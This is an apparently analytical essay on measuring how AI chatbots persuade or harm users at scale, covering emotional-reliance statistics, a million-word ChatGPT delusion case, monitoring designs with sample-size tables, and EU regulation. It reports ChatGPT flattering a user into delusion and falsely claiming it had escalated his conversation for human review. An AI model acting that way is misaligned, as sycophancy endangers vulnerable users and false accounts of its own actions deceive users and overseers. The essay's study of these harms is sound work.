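At about the same time, OpenAI's chief executive said 800 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to Santa Clara University. If 0.15% of them showed signs of unusual attachment, that is 1.2 million people in one week. The three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once. The total for a year is unknown. It would still be 1.2 million if the same people showed these signs every week, and about 62 million if they were different people every week.

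Rare problems are hard to count accurately. Suppose that 0.07% of users have signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand other users. It would flag about 0.16% of all users, more than twice the true share, and most of the people it flagged would not have these signs. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty and warns that its estimates may change considerably as its methods improve.

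The rates also describe people's condition without showing whether ChatGPT caused it. Many people with signs of psychosis would have had them without a chatbot, and some may have turned to ChatGPT because they were already unwell. Attachment to ChatGPT, by contrast, requires using it, but the figure doesn't show how many of these people neglected friends or work as a result, or how many were already lonely and found some comfort.

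OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory replies in conversations about emotional reliance by about 80% in actual use. On a set of deliberately difficult test conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from 50% to 97%. These numbers depend on what counts as acceptable, and the clinicians who judged replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, but the numbers are still useful for comparing versions of a model. OpenAI also announced that it would test every future model for emotional reliance and mental health emergencies before release. As with sycophancy, the new tests were a response to problems in deployed chatbots.

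### One conversation of a million words

Population rates give little idea of how such a conversation develops or whether anyone at the company would intervene. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, examined both questions in a detailed study of one case. With permission from Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner, he analysed a conversation in which ChatGPT had convinced Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands.

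Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that Brooks spent 300 hours over about three weeks talking with ChatGPT. It persuaded him that he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula and that the world's technological infrastructure was in danger. He had no history of mental illness, and Google's Gemini helped him escape the delusion. Adler dates the conversation to May 2025, so most or all of it took place after OpenAI had withdrawn the sycophantic update.

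Earlier that year, OpenAI and MIT had developed and published classifiers, programs that label messages automatically, to study users' emotional wellbeing. Adler later ran some of them on the conversation. According to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages in a sample of 200 showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks. Futurism reports that more than 90% affirmed that he was unique.

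Classifiers that could detect the problem therefore existed while it was happening. Adler told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". But it isn't clear that OpenAI was running them on live conversations at the time, and it had not committed to doing so. The case is better evidence that OpenAI had not set up a response to what a useful tool detected than that its staff ignored warnings.

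The percentages would also be more informative alongside figures for ordinary conversations. If the same classifier found unwavering agreement in 60% of those, an alert based on it would flag too many conversations for reviewers to check. A company would need to know how often the classifiers flag harmless conversations before choosing a threshold for intervening.

Brooks also tried to report the problem himself. ChatGPT told him that it had sent the conversation to OpenAI for human review, but it had no ability to do so. He then wrote to OpenAI's support staff, described severe psychological harm and offered them the transcripts. They replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him and the memories it had stored. When he objected, he received a general message about chatbots making mistakes. He wrote again with more detail, but Adler found no sign that the report reached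 anyone who could act on it. Brooks had identified the harm and explained it plainly, so the difficulty of measuring persuasion does not account for this failure.

OpenAI told Nolan that the conversation involved an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress and begun encouraging breaks during long sessions. It has also worked on recognising dangers that become clear only over time. OpenAI later said this work was limited to self-harm and harm to others, but might extend to biological and cyber risks. It would not cover a false belief that grows slowly with no threat of violence.

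Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, describes a study of such spirals by Moore and colleagues. They recommend testing models for a tendency to encourage delusions and adding filters that flag dangerous conversations, though they acknowledge that privacy could be an obstacle to the filters. A test with invented users avoids this problem but may not reproduce what happens after 300 hours.

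### Evidence of manipulation on a large scale

None of this shows that chatbots are changing the opinions of whole populations. Bengio and colleagues judged in early 2026 that real-world manipulation with AI was not yet widespread. They describe attempts to influence political views, extract money and obtain secrets, as well as companies that place advertising in chatbot conversations. They also cite an estimate that about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is AI-generated.

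That estimate is reassuring about AI-generated propaganda on social media, but much less so about assistants. In the Facebook study of vaccine stories, most of the estimated harm came from unflagged content, so the makeup of flagged posts may be a poor guide to what causes harm. A count of flagged posts would also miss private conversations with a chatbot unless someone posted them.

AI developers also publish reports on influence operations they have disrupted, but these cover only the campaigns they discovered. Embarrassment may hide much of the harm from fraud. Bengio and colleagues note that victims and institutions often hesitate to report AI-driven fraud, and that most evidence on harmful fake content comes from incident databases rather than systematic measurement. The lack of evidence for widespread manipulation therefore counts against the most dramatic claims, but it can't rule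 out a small effect on many people.

The 2026 US midterm elections provided more examples but did not settle the question. The day before the vote, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong and recommending candidates. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that campaigns were also experimenting with AI-written text messages, mostly to hear from more voters but sometimes to persuade them.

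The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a Democratic voter who asked Claude how to vote strategically in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. The voter wanted to keep a Republican from taking one of the two places in the general election and was torn between two other candidates. Claude recommended the incumbent. The two candidates the voter was considering both advanced, eliminating the Republican.

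This was open advice that the user requested, so it is hard to call it manipulation. It could still influence an election if an assistant gave the same advice to everyone who asked a similar question, particularly if it had misjudged the race. Answers vary, so checking whether this happened would require many voters' conversations. Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, reports on an MIT team studying what chatbots tell voters. The researchers said it was too early for definitive conclusions about bias or accuracy, and that they were still working out how to analyse the data rigorously. Their project should eventually show how far the answers lean to one side, but measuring how many votes they changed is a separate and harder task.

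### Missing outcomes and missing comparisons

Company records measure reach best of the four factors that determine how many people a product persuades. They can also help measure net direction, since a company can check which side its assistant's answers favour. But measuring persuasive effect and persistence requires knowing what people believed before the conversation, straight afterwards and months later, which users seldom mention.

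What users say can be a misleading sign of whether a chatbot persuaded them. A user may thank the chatbot and say its answer makes sense only to be polite, and a user who logs off without commenting may have changed their vote. In the Anthropic study, most users who had adopted a false belief expressed continued belief instead of regret, so a company that searched its records for regret would find people who had already recognised their mistake and miss those who had not.

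Even when a user sincerely says that a chatbot changed their mind, we don't know what they would have believed without it. In a few extreme cases, the conversation provides some evidence. Brooks had no history of delusions and came to believe in the formula during the chat, so it is reasonable to think that ChatGPT played a large part. Nolan also describes a man with bipolar and schizoaffective disorders who came to believe that OpenAI had killed a conscious being inside ChatGPT. Police shot him dead after he reportedly charged at them with a knife. ChatGPT had at first seemed to encourage his delusions, but later urged him to get help. Nobody can tell from the messages alone whether he would have had a similar crisis without ChatGPT.

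Even a careful reading of each conversation would not reveal a slight influence on users' opinions. Suppose a million users ask an assistant about a disputed reform, and 52% of them support it a month later. The assistant might have raised support from 51%, lowered it from 53%, or had no effect while the news changed people's minds. The company's records would contain the same questions and answers in all three cases. Surveying people who don't use the assistant would not solve the problem, because they may differ from its users in age, politics and interest in the news.

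## What monitoring would have to measure

A company can find out whether its assistant changes opinions by randomly giving some users a different version and asking both groups the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike in age, politics and interest in the news, so a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the assistant. The hard parts are choosing what to measure, finding enough people, and running the comparison long enough for small effects to add up.

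### What to record

Monitoring should include asking users about particular decisions, such as whether they voted, stopped a medicine or moved their savings, because counting manipulative messages and measuring opinions would not be enough. In experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the frequency of manipulative tactics was a poor guide to whether they worked. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also asked people how much they had learned from the conversation. In the first experiment, the versions that people learned most from changed opinions most, with a correlation of 0.87, but learning had no detectable relation to signing the petition (-0.15). A pop-up asking users whether an answer taught them something might therefore track changes of opinion but miss a version that was unusually good at getting people to act.

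Reliance can grow before any opinion changes. Jones and Bergen suggest that people who treat AI systems as colleagues or partners may come to defer to them, and someone who defers is easier to influence later. Sharma and colleagues rated Claude conversations for potential harm and for four conditions that might make harm more likely: reliance, emotional attachment, treating the AI as an authority, and vulnerability, such as being in a crisis. A company could use their definitions. Both potential and apparent harm were generally more common when these conditions were more severe. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. It would be sensible to examine conversations with each condition separately, and to break results down by country, since Google DeepMind's results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States.

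The company also needs to track, for each account, how often the user asks about a subject and how often the replies favour each side. It could delete the text of the conversations and keep only the counts. Counting severe cases per account would show whether they come from many users or a few, which Sharma and colleagues could not tell. Any such count would be a sensitive record, even without the text.

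The company should report results separately for people who started on each side of a question, so that opposite changes don't cancel out in the average. No company can measure the total effect of all assistants by itself, so someone would also have to survey the general population, asking people which assistants they use and asking everyone the same questions.

### Four designs

A holdout group is a random set of users who do not receive a change. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Facebook has kept since 2013, in which 0.5% of users see no advertisements in their newsfeed. Facebook assigns people to a group when they sign up and never moves them, so the holdout group contains people who have never seen the advertisements. New users join both groups, replacing those who leave. The company behind an assistant could withhold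 a feature such as memory in the same way. It could not keep people on an old model for nine years, but keeping some on a fixed version for one year would show the combined effect of several small changes that each looked harmless compared with the previous version.

In a staggered rollout, everyone gets the new version, but in random order over several weeks, so the company can compare people who have it with people still waiting. This is the easiest of the designs to adopt because companies already release many changes in stages, but the comparison ends when the last group gets the new version. The GPT-4o update that made OpenAI's model more flattering reached everyone in about a day, too quickly for such a comparison.

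Repeated surveys track the same people's reported beliefs and decisions before and after a period of use. With their consent, the company can link the answers to the running count of their conversations. Surveys alone can't show whether use caused a change, so they should be part of a randomised comparison. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts, mostly from online platforms, know about measuring lasting effects. It cites a 21-month experiment on advertising at Pandora, a music service, where methods that ignored the random assignment often misestimated the effect and sometimes got its direction wrong.

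A company can repeat its pre-release check for slant on the live product by using test accounts, which are invented users who repeatedly ask the assistant disputed questions. If 52% of one-sided replies favour one side and 48% the other, about 5,000 such replies are enough to detect the imbalance reliably. Some accounts should have long histories and stated political views, in case the assistant adapts to its user. A slant can also appear after release for commercial reasons. For example, Jones and Bergen raise the possibility that advertisers could pay to control an assistant's biases. Outside researchers can run test accounts without any data from the company.

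Replies can lean towards one side because the evidence does. If the evidence for a medicine is strong, for example, accurate answers will favour it. Test accounts can detect a lean, but someone still has to judge whether it is justified.

### Analysing conversations without reading them

Companies can also learn from real conversations without having staff read them. Sharma and colleagues used Clio, a tool Anthropic built for this purpose (described in Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A Claude model first summarises each conversation and notes features such as its topic, language and length. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title and description. Analysts see a map of the groups, which they can colour by any of the recorded features.

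Clio protects privacy in four steps. The model leaves private details out of the summaries, the software discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, the model leaves private details out of its group descriptions, and a final check removes any description that still contains them. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

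Clio's main advantage for monitoring persuasion is that it can find patterns across accounts. It uncovered a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. In the months before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used it to look for political misuse, and most of what the company removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material. In these cases, people were using Claude to influence others. To look for influence on the users themselves, Anthropic could record which side each reply favoured and compare the totals for each topic.

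Clio would leave out most of what a company needs to know about persuasion. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it covers only one company's product, does not show what people do afterwards, misses rare events and cannot prove that a pattern is absent. Its privacy protections may also remove groups of conversations about some public figures and organisations, which could include local candidates. Clio does not support analysis by location, so slanted answers about one town's election would be hard to find.

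The protections don't guarantee privacy either. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker might extract private information from Clio's output. *Urania* (2025) offers stronger protection through differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the published result. It builds its summaries from keywords that several conversations share. Such methods work well for the slanted assistant, where hiding one person's contribution barely changes a count of a million replies, but poorly for rare harms, where the same protection would obscure a count of five.

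When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it switches off the minimum group size and the final check, and a few authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. A company would need similar access to help users with dangerous delusions. Measuring general influence and finding individuals in trouble therefore require different privacy rules, and the company should keep the two systems separate.

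### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose about half of users support a reform, and the company wants to know whether a new version changes that share. The number of people it must survey in each group is:

n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here p is the share who support the reform and d is the difference to be detected. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d. With p at 0.5 and d at 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points, n is about 3.9 million. With 20,000 people in each group, the smallest difference the company could reliably detect is about 1.4 percentage points. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of people needed.

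Better measurement can considerably reduce the required sample. Most of the noise comes from differences in opinion that exist before the study starts, and a baseline survey lets researchers remove part of it. Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2017), in *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*, show that this multiplies the required sample by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between people's earlier and later answers. In their study of door-to-door canvassing about abortion, ρ averaged 0.5 for a single question but reached 0.9 when they combined several questions into one score.

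The company can also leave out people who never ask about the reform. The table assumes that 15% of users ask about it, the same share of American chatbot users who asked about the midterms. Each difference is an average across all users.

| Design | People per group to detect 0.1 points | Smallest difference detectable with 20,000 per group |
|---|---|---|
| One question afterwards | 3.9 million | 1.4 points |
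| The same question before and after | 2.9 million | 1.2 points |
| Several questions before and after | 750,000 | 0.6 points |
| One question, only people who ask about the reform | 90,000 | 0.2 points |
| Several questions before and after, only people who ask | 17,000 | 0.1 points |

The last row understates the difficulty. Nobody knows in advance who will ask, so the company would have to survey about 112,000 people in each group at the start to end up with 17,000 who do. The 0.9 correlation may also be too high for a new reform on which people have no settled view. The table also assumes that the assistant moves the combined score, which is a scale, as much relative to its normal spread as it moves the yes-or-no answer. Finally, the comparison is fair only if the two versions don't affect who asks. If one version encouraged political questions, it would attract a different set of people.

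Asking people the same question twice could change their answers, for instance because they want to seem consistent. *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias* (2020) tested this in six studies and found little or no distortion. A later paper, *Repeated Measure Designs in Survey Experiments*, cautions that those participants were fairly experienced survey-takers, who may react differently from other people.

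Getting people to answer may be harder. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sent survey invitations to 9.6 million Facebook users and got 53,083 usable responses, or about 0.55%. At that rate, getting the 7.8 million answers needed for the first row of the table would take 1.4 billion invitations.

The version a person uses can also affect whether they respond. In the Facebook study, the response rate was 3.1% among people who saw no advertisements and 2.4% among people who did. Suppose the same happened with an assistant, and the extra respondents in one group were 10 points more supportive of the reform than the others. Even if nobody had changed their mind, the extra respondents would make up more than a fifth of that group's answers and raise its average by over two points, enough to obscure the effect the company was looking for.

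Broockman and colleagues' approach largely avoids this. The researchers first recruit people willing to answer surveys, then randomly assign only those people to the two versions. In their experience, about 75% of people who complete a first online survey answer the next one. They can also use the first survey to check whether different kinds of people drop out of each group. The company also only has to give the comparison version to thousands of people instead of millions.

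The company needs no survey to measure behaviour it already records for everyone. If two million of an assistant's 100 million users kept the old version, the company could compare them with the other 98 million and detect a change of 0.1 percentage points in, say, the share who keep talking after they have said goodbye. But behaviour can be very noisy. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, examined 25 large advertising experiments, most of which reached millions of customers. People's spending varied so much that a useful experiment could easily require more than 10 million person-weeks of data. According to a World Bank blog post about the research, only 10 of the 25 were large enough to detect whether the advertising had any effect on customers' behaviour.

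### Harms that would remain invisible

Even a large survey can miss rare harms. If 20,000 people take part and none suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as 0.015%. Among 100 million users, that would be 15,000 people. Companies have to find such cases through complaints, reports from doctors and families, and detectors that flag dangerous conversations.

Harm to a small group is much easier to measure if the company knows whom to study. To detect a 10-point effect that falls only on the most vulnerable 1%, a simple survey of all users would need millions of people, but a survey of only those vulnerable users would need about 400 in each group being compared. The company can't recruit those users unless it knows what makes people vulnerable.

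A comparison between two versions also can't reveal the effect of anything they have in common. If the old and new versions lean equally toward the same party, their users' views will shift by the same amount and the difference will be zero. Test accounts could still find the lean, and the company could then measure its effect by removing it for some users.

Loss of disagreement within a profession would be just as hard to detect, because members in the holdout group would still encounter the assistant's view in colleagues' papers and at conferences. A company could measure whether its users' opinions became more alike, but it would have no separate profession to compare them with.

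### Obstacles and possible answers

Once nearly everybody uses AI, no company can find a large control group of people who don't use it, and people in a holdout group may open a rival's assistant. This matters less to a company comparing two versions, but it makes the effect of using an assistant at all hard to measure. Researchers could pay randomly chosen people to stop for a month, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did to measure how much people valued Facebook. They emailed real offers to 381 people, of whom 113 stayed away for the full month. The people who accept such offers are probably those who rely on the product least.

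Users also influence each other. If someone with the slanted version repeats its arguments to a friend in the comparison group, the friend's opinion shifts the same way and the measured effect shrinks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe a related limit of the Facebook holdout, which shows what happens when one person stops seeing advertisements while everyone else continues, but not what would happen if advertisements disappeared for everybody. A company can capture some of these wider effects by assigning whole towns or workplaces to one version. This requires more people, because neighbours tend to think alike. If 1% of the variation in opinion is between towns and the company surveys 100 people in each, it needs about twice as many people as it would if it assigned them individually.

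Platforms rarely run experiments long enough to detect slow effects. Sigerson and colleagues report that a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months. The experts thought early results usually point in the right direction, and Netflix found that decisions made after two weeks would match those made after two months in 95% of 200 experiments. But when Facebook stopped using some of its measures of content quality for a random group of users, they were more active after a month and less active after two years. These are measures of use, and nobody knows whether beliefs follow the same pattern. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long experiment. A company would need only a few to learn which early signs predict later effects.

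False alarms increase with the number of comparisons. According to Sigerson and colleagues, platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year. A company that measured one belief in each of 10,000 harmless experiments should expect about 500 false alarms. A single study with 20 outcomes in each of 10 subgroups makes 200 comparisons and would produce about 10. The simplest remedy is to choose one main outcome before the study starts and treat the others as leads to check with new participants. Of 10 false leads, usually none or one would reappear in that check. A threshold strict enough for all 200 comparisons would be safer but would require about 2.6 times as many people.

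Recording political beliefs is risky because the records could leak, or a government could demand them. The company should survey only volunteers, tell them which conversations it will link to their answers, and delete the link when the study ends. An outside research organisation could hold the survey answers so that the company never learns what any particular user believes. This would also reduce the danger of the data being used to train a more persuasive assistant, since data on what changes people's minds would be ideal for that. Jones and Bergen warn that developers could use such feedback to improve persuasion quickly, so the company should keep monitoring results out of its training data.

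Withholding a change can also harm people. If a company has good evidence that a new version prevents suicides, it should give that version to everyone, even though it will learn less. Random assignment is easier to defend when nobody knows which version is better, or when limited supply means some people have to wait anyway. Even then, an independent ethics board should review the plan, which did not happen with the Facebook study. The plan should state what result would end the experiment early.

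### A minimum design for 100 million users

A basic monitoring system for an assistant with 100 million users could have the following parts. The sizes assume response rates like those in the Facebook study, with 75% of people answering each later survey.

| Part | Size | What it could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | 100 disputed questions each month and after every major change, with 5,000 one-sided replies to each where possible | A 52–48 lean on any one question |
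| Conversation analysis | One million conversations a month | Common patterns, and how many people ask about each subject |
| Holdout group | Two million users who keep the previous version for three months | A change of 0.1 points in recorded behaviour |
| Survey panel | 71,000 volunteers, with follow-ups after one and six months | A change of 0.6 points in opinion across the panel |
| Vulnerable users | At least 400 per group who complete the study | An effect of 10 points |
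| Serious incidents | Every credible report, which a person reads | Individual cases too rare for the other parts |

The panel is the most important part of the system because no other part measures beliefs. The company would invite about 13 million users, and roughly 40,000 should still be taking part after six months. Half would use the ordinary assistant, and the other half would use the same model with instructions to give each side of a dispute equal weight and avoid flattery. Both halves would receive every new model and safety fix. Since instructions alone sometimes fail to stop flattery, the company would have to use test accounts to check that the two versions behave differently.

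Every survey would ask the same questions about beliefs, decisions and reliance, and would ask which other assistants people use. If several companies adopted these questions, researchers could compare their products and estimate a combined effect. To measure gradual change across versions, a company could keep a few hundred thousand users on one version for a year, updating it only with safety fixes.

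Before starting, the company should write down the main outcome it will measure and what it would do about each possible result. *SQR* (2018), a guide to releasing software in stages, observes that most long-term holdouts end without anyone learning anything, and recommends them only where there is a clear question to answer.

The computing would be cheap. Half a million test replies would cost about $25,000 at the 5 cents per conversation that Chen and colleagues paid, and running a million conversations through Clio would cost about $490 at its 2024 price. Recruiting and paying the panel would cost far more, around $800,000 for the three rounds if each person received $5 per survey.

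If 15% of users ask about a subject, each group in the final panel would include about 3,000 of them. The company could then detect a change of about 1.6 points among people who ask about that subject, or 0.24 points across all users, which is 240,000 people. A slant that changed the views of 0.1% of users, or 100,000 people, would probably go undetected in the panel. The company could still find the slant itself using the test accounts, and correct it without first proving how many people it had influenced.

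## Who would act on monitoring, and which harms still need a test before release

A model that fails the test at a release gate stays unreleased by default, but when monitoring finds a problem, the product stays in use unless somebody acts. Somebody has to notice the result, believe it, and change a product that people like and that may be earning money. Monitoring can therefore replace a release gate only if a rule specifies who must act, how soon, and with what powers.

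### Giving monitoring a consequence

A company should decide which results would count as an alarm before it has any. Otherwise its staff can explain away almost any result. No rule obliged OpenAI to stop the release of the flattering GPT-4o update when its expert testers felt uneasy about it.

Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies rarely make structured, standardised safety claims that outsiders could verify or disprove. The essay is about losing control of AI, but the point applies to persuasion too. Nobody can disprove a company's statement that it "monitors for political bias", but an outsider could disprove a statement that, on each of 100 disputed questions, no more than 52% of an assistant's one-sided replies favour the same side.

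The table gives example rules for an assistant with 100 million users. The alarm levels are close to the smallest effects that a monitoring system of realistic size could detect, and the deadlines are illustrative.

| Alarm | Required response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts find a 52–48 lean on a disputed question, and a repeat confirms it | Show that the evidence justifies the lean, or correct it | Two weeks |
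| The ordinary assistant moves opinion in the survey panel by 0.6 points more than a balanced version | Publish the result, then find and remove the cause | Two months |
| A new version endorses bad behaviour five percentage points more often than the last one | Restore the previous version | Two days |
| A feature moves vulnerable users 10 points towards a harmful choice | Switch the feature off until a fix works | One week |
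| A user or relative credibly reports severe harm | Someone with authority over the product reads the report and replies | One day |

The repeat test for a lean limits false alarms. With 100 questions a month, about five would look slanted by chance. Testing those five again with new replies would leave about one false alarm every four months. A real 52–48 lean would have a 64% chance of failing both tests in a given month and an 87% chance of doing so at least once in two months.

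The company also has to name the person who decides, and that person's pay should not depend on how much people use the product. Allan Brooks's warnings to OpenAI's support staff seem never to have reached anyone with that authority. OpenAI's rule for its most serious cyber alerts is a better example, because staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can quickly establish that the alarm was false. A slower rule could work for persuasion. If the company had not justified or corrected a confirmed lean within two weeks, the previous version of the model would return automatically. Inaction would then keep the new version out of use, as it does at a gate before release.

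The decision-maker needs the power to rewrite the system prompt, switch off a feature such as memory, or restore an earlier version. Restoring an earlier version works only if the developer keeps one ready to run and that version was acceptable. Other companies may have built the model into their own apps, so the developer's contracts should require them to accept corrections.

Outsiders need enough access to check the company's measurements of harm, because the company also profits from the product. Without reading private conversations, they could check how the company assigned users to groups, what it asked them and whether the analysis followed the plan. The company should also publish results that show no effect, since otherwise nobody could tell whether it was releasing only the convenient ones.

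The government's role is less clear. If a regulator could order a company to change how its assistant describes a tax reform, it could use that power to help the government that proposed the reform. It would be safer for the regulator to make sure the company runs the tests, meets the deadlines and publishes the results, and to leave the question of what counts as balanced to open debate.

### Reach in the AI Act

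The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for models with "systemic risk". Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, collected the passages that link this risk to reach. According to one recital (an introductory paragraph that guides the Act's interpretation), systemic risk increases with both a model's capabilities and its reach. According to another, a model should count as having systemic risk if it has either high-impact capabilities or a significant impact on the EU market because of its reach. When the Commission classifies a model, an annex requires it to consider the number of registered end users, among other criteria. Under the same annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

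In practice, the Act still selects models mainly by capability. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can also classify other models if it finds their capabilities or impact equivalent. But the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities, and the experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's code of practice want the Commission to say clearly that the duties cover only such risks. The duties would then not cover the slanted assistant if it ran on an older model.

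Röttger and colleagues wrote their study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, which published it as outside advice, not as the Commission's position. They propose that the Commission consider a model's reach when deciding whether it carries systemic risk. The danger they describe resembles the slanted assistant. In one of their examples, a model tends to argue against AI regulation when asked about it, and this sways some users.

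They define reach as the number of people who interact with a model directly, and would measure it in four steps.

1. Each month, every company that gives people access to a model reports how many registered users sent it more than a set number of requests. For people without accounts, the company counts internet addresses instead.
2. It also reports how many customers connected their own software to the model. One such customer might run an app with a million users, so the app's owner reports those users separately.
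3. A regulator adds up the reports for each model.
4. If the total is above a trigger threshold, probably in the millions, the model's reach counts towards systemic risk.

Small companies would not have to report. Röttger and colleagues expect a reporting threshold in the thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of companies. They suggest that companies start reporting several months before the regulator fixes either threshold, because nobody yet knows how users are spread across models.

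Reporting these numbers would take little extra work, because most companies already track them. Röttger and colleagues considered surveys as an alternative, but people often don't know which version of a model they are using. However, the proposal leaves out people who only read AI-written posts, so it would miss most of the audience of an influence campaign. It also leaves out people who run a downloaded model on their own computers. And because it counts each version of a model separately, a company that spread 100 million users evenly over 50 versions would report only two million for each. Counting closely related versions together would fix that.

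The regulator would also know nothing about what people discuss with a model. It couldn't distinguish a programming tool from a companion app with the same number of users, although the companion app is much more likely to affect people's private decisions.

Röttger and colleagues believe that risks from reach are "almost certainly materialising right now". That claim is stronger than the experiments support, since models behaving naturally had no detectable effect in the trial by Aldahoul and colleagues. Röttger and colleagues also say that reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes, which fits the example of the slanted assistant. Counting users therefore cannot replace looking for the rare model that could do severe damage with a small audience.

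They acknowledge three objections to using reach. It would burden more companies and might distract from more severe risks, regulators would need experts on society as well as security, and some governments would see rules about bias as political. They also consider whether classifying a model would help. Most duties in the draft code they examine are general enough to apply to slant, and a company's risk report could include tests for bias. Some duties, such as protecting a model's parameters from theft, have little to do with slant.

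### The EU Code after release

The Code's duties continue after a model goes on sale. A company has to monitor the model, take account of serious incidents, and run lighter tests at points it chooses in advance. It can base these points on time, computing power or user access, so it could commit to retesting an assistant whenever its number of users doubles. If the monitoring, incidents or lighter tests give cause for concern, the company has to look more closely or repeat the full assessment. If it then finds the risk unacceptable, it has to add protections and assess the model again.

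The Code thus links monitoring to required action more firmly than OpenAI's published passage on manipulation does. It also requires a company to state who is responsible for assessing and reducing each risk, and to report its actions to the EU's AI Office. However, the company sets its own thresholds for acting. If it never decides how large a shift in opinion would be unacceptable, it can monitor for years without having to act.

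Under the Code's incident reporting rules, companies have to keep track of relevant information in advance, because it may be scattered or overwritten by the time they learn of a serious incident. That would help investigators reconstruct a case like Brooks's. But nobody would report a gradual change in millions of people's opinions, because it has no date and no identifiable victim.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

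The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, already places extra duties on services that reach a set number of users. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*), making it the first AI chatbot to receive this status (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*).

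By January 2027, OpenAI must start assessing and reducing risks that include harm to elections, to minors and to users' mental well-being. This list suits dispersed influence better than the AI Act's definition because none of these risks depends on a model being especially capable. OpenAI will also need independent audits, and the Commission can investigate how the service works. Researchers vetted by regulators can request data to study these risks, and others can collect publicly accessible data. Fines can reach 6% of global annual revenue, according to *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026).

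It is not settled whether the law covers ordinary conversation. Stan, citing reporting by Politico, explains that it should apply when someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but perhaps not when they discuss whom to vote for. Experiments on persuasion have mostly measured the second kind of conversation. But OpenAI has to assess risks from the design of its service and from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as one. The Commission calls ChatGPT a hybrid service and says in its announcement that it can investigate related systems "where applicable", which leaves the question open.

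The designation was also slow. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reported that OpenAI had announced 120 million monthly EU users the previous October, and that the Commission hoped to finish the procedure in the first quarter of 2026. ChatGPT was already well over the threshold when OpenAI made that announcement, and the extra duties will begin about 15 months after it. A rule that depends on reach would work faster if companies had to forecast their audience before a launch and start preparing for the duties then.

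### Independent assessors inside the companies

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside researchers work inside the companies to check their safety claims. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why outsiders want this access. Many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model itself, including whether its monitors cover every deployment and how staff respond to worrying results. Someone who tests only the finished model can't see either.

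Anthropic gave a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, what it calls employee-like access (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members can publish findings without a company veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

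OpenAI signed agreements with the four organisations listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them have set out their own terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | Access | Subject | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Risks from Anthropic's models, starting with how much AI is speeding up its research | Anthropic can require redactions |
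| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with selected models and internal tests | How well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on models used only inside the company |

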